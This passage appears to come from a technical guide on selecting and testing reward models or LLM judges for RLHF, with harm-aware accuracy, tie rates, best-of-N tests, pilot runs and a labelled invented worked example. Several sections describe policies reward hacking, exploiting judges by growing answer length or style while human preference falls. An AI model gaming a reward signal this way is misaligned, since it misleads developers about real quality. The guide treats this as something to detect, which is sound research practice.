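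When one constraint was much easier at the start, a policy trained with partial credit could learn only that one, while a policy trained with an all-or-nothing reward could learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. All-or-nothing rewards are unreliable if answers that meet both constraints are rare. In one of the main settings, the policy trained with this reward learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

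### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy penalises every misranked pair, including those that would do no harm. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which uses the judge's average score for the policy's own answers to the same prompt. It counts a pair as correct if:

score of rejected answer < max(score of chosen answer, policy's average score)

If there are several rejected answers, the highest-scoring one has to meet the condition. Here are three invented pairs, with a policy average of 0.5 for each prompt:

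| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Wrong | Wrong |

The judge misranks the second pair, but both answers score below the policy's average, so training makes both less likely. In the third pair, training increases the probability of the rejected answer more than that of the chosen one. Ranking accuracy is 1 in 3, and harm-aware accuracy is 2 in 3.

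The measure needs only preference labels and a few sampled answers per prompt (Shang and colleagues used ten), which takes little compute compared with a training run. But it can understate errors, because preference labels don't show how good the chosen answer is. If the chosen answer in the second pair were the best one available, scoring it at 0.2 would be a serious mistake.

### Thirteen judges and four policies

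To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. They used RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback. They treated ArmoRM's judgments as the ground truth, using it both to relabel the test pairs and to score the trained policies. Some runs with GRPO gave similar results.

They compared the measures in two ways. One was the rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward. The other was the regret from choosing the judge with the highest accuracy:

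regret = 100 × (gain with the best judge − gain with the chosen judge) / (gain with the best judge)

This differs from Wen and colleagues' regret, which compares training with a judge to training with the truth. Here the comparison is with the best of the 13 judges. These figures are calculated from the published results for each judge:

| Policy | Correlation, ranking accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ranking accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
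|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts better but that the correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. The improvement comes almost entirely from the two Llama policies. For the Qwen policy, the two measures are identical for ten of the 13 judges, presumably because this untuned model's own answers have such a low average score that few rejected answers score lower. For OLMo, selecting by harm-aware accuracy leads to a worse judge.

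With 13 judges, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these comes close. The zero regret on the two Llama policies is also fragile, because GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the judge selected in both cases, beat the runner-up on harm-aware accuracy by only two to four prompts out of 500.

A judge's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. Of the 13 judges, an InternLM2 reward model with 1.8 billion parameters trained the best OLMo policy. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same judge lowered the true reward by 1.95, while each of the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the starting one in only 0.9% of comparisons. The judge's ranking accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, above the middle of the group, and its harm-aware accuracy did not clearly indicate a problem either.

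A judge with a high benchmark score could still train a weak policy. Of the 13 judges, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest RewardBench 2 score (84.1) and RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest (30.6), yet RM-Gemma-2B trained the better policy for three of the four models, according to ArmoRM's scores. GPT-4's comparisons also favored RM-Gemma-2B for the larger Llama model, where its policy beat the starting policy 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the Skywork model's policy.

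However, the weak correlations depend heavily on using ArmoRM as the truth. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the truth and ArmoRM in its place among the judges. They report that harm-aware accuracy again did better, but their figures also show much stronger correlations for both measures. The rank correlation is about 0.76 for ranking accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, compared with −0.1 and 0.4 when ArmoRM was the truth.

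The correlations are high partly because five of the 13 judges come from the same Skywork series as the new ground-truth reward model. Those five trained the five policies that it scored highest. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0.5 and 0.7, based on only eight judges. Razin and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also use a reward model as the ground truth, so none of the three studies can show how accuracy, variance or harm-aware accuracy would relate to people's opinions of the trained policy.

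## Selecting a judge for a training run

Training a full policy with every candidate judge is rarely practical, so a developer should narrow the field with quick tests and reserve training runs for the last two or three candidates. The tests should use the developer's own policy where possible, because a judge that works well with one policy can fail with another.

### Setting minimums and weights before seeing scores

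Before testing any judges, the developer should decide which objectives can't be traded off, set a minimum score for each, and choose weights for the rest. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to pick weights that favour a particular judge.

The same targets should apply to the trained policy, since training can improve one objective at the expense of another. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF raised three models' scores on ArenaHard by 18 to 20 points but lowered their scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, by 12 to 21 points. The team attributed this partly to the reward model favouring qualities that can conflict with strict constraints.

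A minimum can also be part of the reward. The same team then trained the models to follow instructions, and found in early experiments that rewarding only obedience made the answers worse in other ways. A badly written summary, for example, got full marks if it stayed under 300 words. For the models that always reason before answering, they therefore combined a program's check with the reward model's score:

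reward = 0 if the answer breaks a constraint

reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) if it obeys them all

Here z is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above the average for that prompt. An answer that follows every constraint gets 1.5 if its quality is average and 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better. An answer that breaks a constraint gets 0, even if it is well written. With this reward, instruction following improved significantly and ArenaHard scores fell only slightly.

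The developer must also decide which answers the judge will score. *Nemotron-Cascade* left maths prompts out of RLHF because a program can check those answers more reliably, and reports that including them lowered accuracy on AIME25 by 2%.

A judge that will filter a dataset needs a different test from one that will rank answers to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had reward models select the highest-scoring answers from a pool covering many prompts. On HelpSteer, the model that best ranked answers to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set than a model that was also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

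### Using public benchmarks to discard weak candidates

Public benchmarks are good at exposing judges that don't work at all. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a reward model built on Qwen3-14B scored 91.7% on RewardBench with the base model's thinking mode off, but only 46.4%, which is below chance, with it on. Running a benchmark takes little compute and can reveal such a fault before it ruins a training run. In the same paper, reward models with low RewardBench scores typically trained poor policies, although the top scorer didn't necessarily train the best one.

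A sensible rule is to drop candidates that score far below the leaders and ignore the order of the rest. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to label pairs of answers for training. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a prompted judge, scored 74.4%. But in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse, so they chose the Qwen judge.

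They don't report the size of the drop or its cause. About 8 points of the Skywork model's 9.5-point lead came from two domains, Focus and precise instruction following. The two judges were level on Factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results in Malik and colleagues' experiment. This might explain why the Skywork model had no advantage, but not why its labels did harm.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe behind a top-ranked judge rather than use the released model. Developers can then train a judge from the same starting model as the policy, which avoids the mismatch that hurt the paper's PPO runs.

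### Labelling the policy's own answers

The remaining judges should next rank answers from the policy that the developer plans to train. A few hundred pairs of answers are enough for a useful test. The developer samples prompts from the training set, generates two answers to each with the settings planned for training, and has people pick the better answer on each objective without seeing any judge's score. These pairs contain the policy's mistakes, which may be missing from a benchmark made with other models.

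With 300 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If two judges disagree on 20% of the pairs, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A 5-point lead is probably real, but a 2-point lead is too small to act on. Random pairs may include few conflicts between objectives, so the developer should add separate batches of them, such as 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones that look dangerous.

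The developer can also use the sampled answers to calculate harm-aware accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that the same samples can be reused for every candidate judge.

The developer should then have a language model rewrite the pairs with their styles swapped, as in RM-Bench, and run the judges again. Someone has to check that the rewriting didn't add or remove errors. If a judge is much more accurate on one version than on the other, the policy will probably learn the style that the judge favours.

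### Measuring tied scores

A judge can make few outright mistakes and still give many answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a tie rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that get identical rewards.

In their example, six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Eight answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the six that scored 0.8 form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 54%. GRPO would give each of the six a credit of +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. The policy would learn to avoid the worst answer, but not which of the six is best. If all eight had scored 0.8, every credit would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

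Equally good answers should get equal scores, so a tie isn't always a fault. A judge that scores four answers 1 and another four 0 ties on 12 of the 28 pairs (43%), but its scores are useful if the first four are better. The most informative figure is how often a judge ties two answers that human labellers could tell apart.

### Choosing the judge's instructions

For a prompted judge, the tie rate depends partly on the instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions by training two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and it checked each answer against a rubric. By default, it took one criterion at a time, wrote a critique, and then gave a verdict of true or false. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on four test sets, which makes 16 comparisons for each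 change:

| Change | Best results, smaller judge | Best results, larger judge | Effect on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings |
| Verdict before critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | More in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 |

The second row compares three options because the team also tried a verdict with no critique. Its total of 12 out of 16 includes two ties for first place.

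Ratings beat true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. The result for the larger judge is more convincing, and the reduction in ties is a more plausible explanation for it than better accuracy. That judge's ratings agreed less well with the reference labels than its true/false verdicts did in all four settings, although the two accuracies aren't fully comparable because a rating gets partial credit for being close.

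But ties can't explain how the order of verdict and critique affected the results. With the smaller judge, giving the verdict first produced more ties than the default in every setting, yet the policies trained this way did best, or equal best, on every test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's critique can be wrong and lead it to a wrong verdict.

In one medical setting, the larger judge gave verdicts without critiques and tied 69% of pairs. All eight rewards were identical for 39% of prompts, but the policy trained with this judge did about as well as the others. A high tie rate is therefore a reason to examine a judge more closely, but it is not enough on its own to reject one.

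One way to reduce ties is to use the judge's uncertainty about its rating. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge rate each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. Another answer might score 4.1, so the two wouldn't tie even though the most likely rating for both is 4.

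Averaging reduced ties from 14.7% to zero on 60,829 pairs, but agreement with the preferred answers rose only from 75.4% to 76.7%, with ties counted as misses. Breaking the whole-number ratings' ties at random would have gotten about half of them right, bringing agreement to about 83%, so it would have worked better than averaging on this data. On RewardBench 2, however, averaging raised the judge's score from 69.8% to 74.4%. A developer should therefore check that averaging improves accuracy as well as reducing ties.

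Letting the judge reason before rating made it about 15 times slower and slightly less accurate. It also brought back most of the ties, because after reasoning the judge usually put nearly all its probability on a single number.

### Best-of-N with an independent grader

The next test is to have each judge select answers. The policy generates, say, 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and a separate grader scores the answer that each judge ranks highest. The grader should be a person or a model unrelated to the judges, so that it is less likely to share their biases. The results are easiest to interpret as a share of the possible gain:

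share = (selected answer − average answer) / (best answer − average answer)

A judge that picks at random gets about 0, and one that always finds the best answer gets 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test with 4 to 40 answers per question. In all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and number of answers, the selected answers scored higher than a single unselected one. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. However, one of the two judges came from the grader's model family, and both had the same rubrics as the grader, so a developer without rubrics would probably see smaller gains.

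A judge that can only compare two answers at a time can choose the best of several through a knockout tournament. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used this method instead of training a policy with each of their judges, which would have taken several full RLHF runs. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight answers to each creative-writing prompt from the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2. The judge compared them in four random pairs, then compared the winners until one answer was left. This takes seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winning answer with a reference answer.

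The three judges shared a base model and differed in their training:

| Judge's training | RewardBench 2, without Ties | RM-Bench, chat | Tournament win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts | 74.8% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| Learning from annotators' written reasons | 74.8% | 76.7% | 61.2% |
| The same, using only selected words | 77.2% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The first two judges have the same average on RewardBench 2, but their tournament results differ by 5.6 points. RM-Bench's chat scores rank all three judges in the same order as the tournament, which is a reason to focus more on the part of a benchmark closest to the intended task. The 2-point gap between the last two judges could be chance, since with 250 prompts each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points. The results also don't include a randomly chosen answer as a baseline, so they don't show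 how much any judge improved on no selection.

The tournament leaves out policy updates, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge or whether training would be stable. The answers also came from GLM-4.5-Air, not from a policy the developer wanted to train. Only the winning answer counts in the tournament, whereas GRPO uses the rewards of all eight answers, so a judge could do well in the tournament while scoring the weaker answers inaccurately.

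### Running pilots and watching for reward hacking

Testing those things requires short pilot training runs. Each pilot should use a different finalist as the judge but start from the same policy, with the prompts, algorithm and settings planned for the full run.

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, how well a dataset worked depended on the training algorithm. For one dataset, they used no judge and treated answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than those from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. With DPO, this dataset produced the largest average improvement, 13.7 points, mostly because of gains on AlpacaEval. It did much worse with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. A simple rule like this is a useful baseline for a DPO pilot, because a judge that can't beat it may not be worth using.

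Pilot runs also need to be repeated. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DPO training on the same data with different random seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. It was 0.4 points even when the seed was the same, because of small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. They disregard differences below 0.8 points. Reinforcement learning probably varies more, so each finalist should get at least two runs.

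A developer can't use the judge's own score to decide when to stop training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with small Qwen3 judges eventually got very high scores from those judges. But scores from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger judge, became very low for the policies trained with non-reasoning judges. For those trained with reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores peaked higher and fell less, but still declined as training continued.

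The developer should set aside some prompts and part of the labelling budget before starting. At regular intervals, people compare the policy's new answers to these prompts with the starting policy's answers. These comparisons need new labels because labels on old answers don't cover behaviours that emerge during training. If the judge's score keeps rising while the human win rate levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. A separate model can grade the answers between human checks.

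### A worked selection

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to train a chat model to be correct and helpful, weighted 60% and 40%. For safety, the judge must prefer the refusal on at least 90% of dangerous requests and the answer on at least 90% of harmless requests that look alarming. Judges A and C are reward models, and B is a prompted judge. All three score well enough on a public benchmark to remain candidates.

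| Test | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 84% | 76% | 79% |
| Dangerous requests (100 pairs) | 95% | 94% | 78% |
| Harmless requests (100 pairs) | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Correctness (300 pairs) | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Helpfulness (same 300 pairs) | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Weighted accuracy | 75.8% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Correctness when the wrong answer is longer and formatted | 58% | 70% | 66% |
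| Tied pairs | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Best-of-16, graded out of 10 | 6.6 | 6.4 | Not run |

Judge C has the highest weighted accuracy but fails on dangerous requests. Its score of 78% on those requests has a standard error of about 4 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The developer therefore drops Judge C.

Judge A leads Judge B by 1.6 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 300 pairs. Judge A's accuracy falls to 58% when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, which is a warning sign but doesn't break any rule set at the start. Judge B at first gave both answers the same rating in 41% of pairs. Averaging over its possible ratings cut this to 3% without lowering its accuracy, so the developer uses that version throughout.

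In the best-of-16 test, the average answer scores 5.0 and the best available one scores 7.5. The answers judge A picks score 6.6, a gain of 1.6 out of a possible 2.5, or 64%. Judge B achieves 56% of the possible gain. So far, A is ahead on the benchmark, on the policy's own answers and in the best-of-16 test.

The developer then runs two pilots of 150 steps with each judge. At each checkpoint, people compare each policy's answers to 200 reserved prompts with the starting policy's answers. They vote separately on correctness and helpfulness, and the win rates combine the votes using the original weights. The table averages the two runs for each judge:

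| Step | A's score | Win rate with A | Words per answer | B's score | Win rate with B | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | – | 200 | 5.6 | – | 200 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 57% | 240 | 6.1 | 55% | 210 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 54% | 320 | 6.5 | 59% | 220 |
| 150 | 3.0 | 47% | 430 | 6.7 | 61% | 235 |

Judge A's score rises throughout training, but by step 150 people slightly prefer the starting policy's answers. The trained policy's answers have more than doubled in length, which fits the weakness found by swapping styles. Best-of-16 sampling didn't reveal this problem because the starting policy almost never writes 430-word answers.

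Stopping the runs with A at step 50 would have given a win rate of 57%, which isn't clearly worse than B's 61%. But the policies trained with B were still improving, so the developer chooses B. After checking that B's policy still meets the safety requirements, the developer has people compare it with the starting policy on 500 new prompts. B's policy wins 58% of the comparisons. A small drop from 61% is normal, because the developer picked the highest of several noisy results.

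### What the tests and the judge cost

This example uses 4,400 human comparisons: 1,500 for the original pairs (three annotators per pair), 2,400 for the pilots and 500 for the final check. At two minutes each, they take about 147 hours. The four pilots total 600 training steps, three-quarters of the roughly 800 that *Nemotron-Cascade* used for RLHF. A developer who doesn't have the resources for all this should keep the labelled pairs and best-of-N, which need no training, and use what is left for human checks during the full run.

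Running pilots on a smaller policy would save compute but might favour the wrong judge for the real one. Shorter pilots on the real policy are probably safer, but they may end before reward hacking appears. They can also favour a judge whose scores vary widely, because such a judge changes the policy quickly.

The judge can also be a major expense. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, 800 training steps with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt required scoring about 819,000 answers. A reward model reads each answer once, but a judge that checks ten rubric criteria separately would need about 8.2 million calls. Checking all ten in one call costs far less, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list.

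*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter judge that compares every pair of answers to a prompt, reasoning about both answers before scoring them. With eight answers per prompt, a run of the same size would need 2.9 million comparisons. The recipe also adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus to concise answers that are good enough, so developers may still have to correct for length even with a large judge.

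### When pilots and the benchmark disagree

If the benchmark leader does badly in a pilot, the developer should first look for a mistake in the setup, such as a wrong prompt format or a judge that reads the policy's private reasoning as part of the answer. Rescoring some benchmark items with the training code is a quick check. If the judge doesn't reach its published score, the problem is probably in the code.

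For the pilot results to be reliable, the gap between judges should be larger than the difference between repeated runs, and people should agree with the grades from any model that scored the answers. It also helps to compare the judges on the benchmark domains closest to the task, since the top judge's lead may come from skills that the policy doesn't need.

If the disagreement remains, the choice should rest on the pilot, because it tests the actual combination of judge, policy and algorithm. The result applies only to that combination, so a new policy or algorithm requires new pilots. The losing judge may still be useful for best-of-N sampling.

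When every finalist makes the policy worse, the developer can stop training early, use the best judge only for best-of-N sampling, or collect more preference labels on the answers that the judges overrated. If the finalists do equally well, lower cost is usually a better reason to choose a judge than a lead of a few points on a public benchmark.
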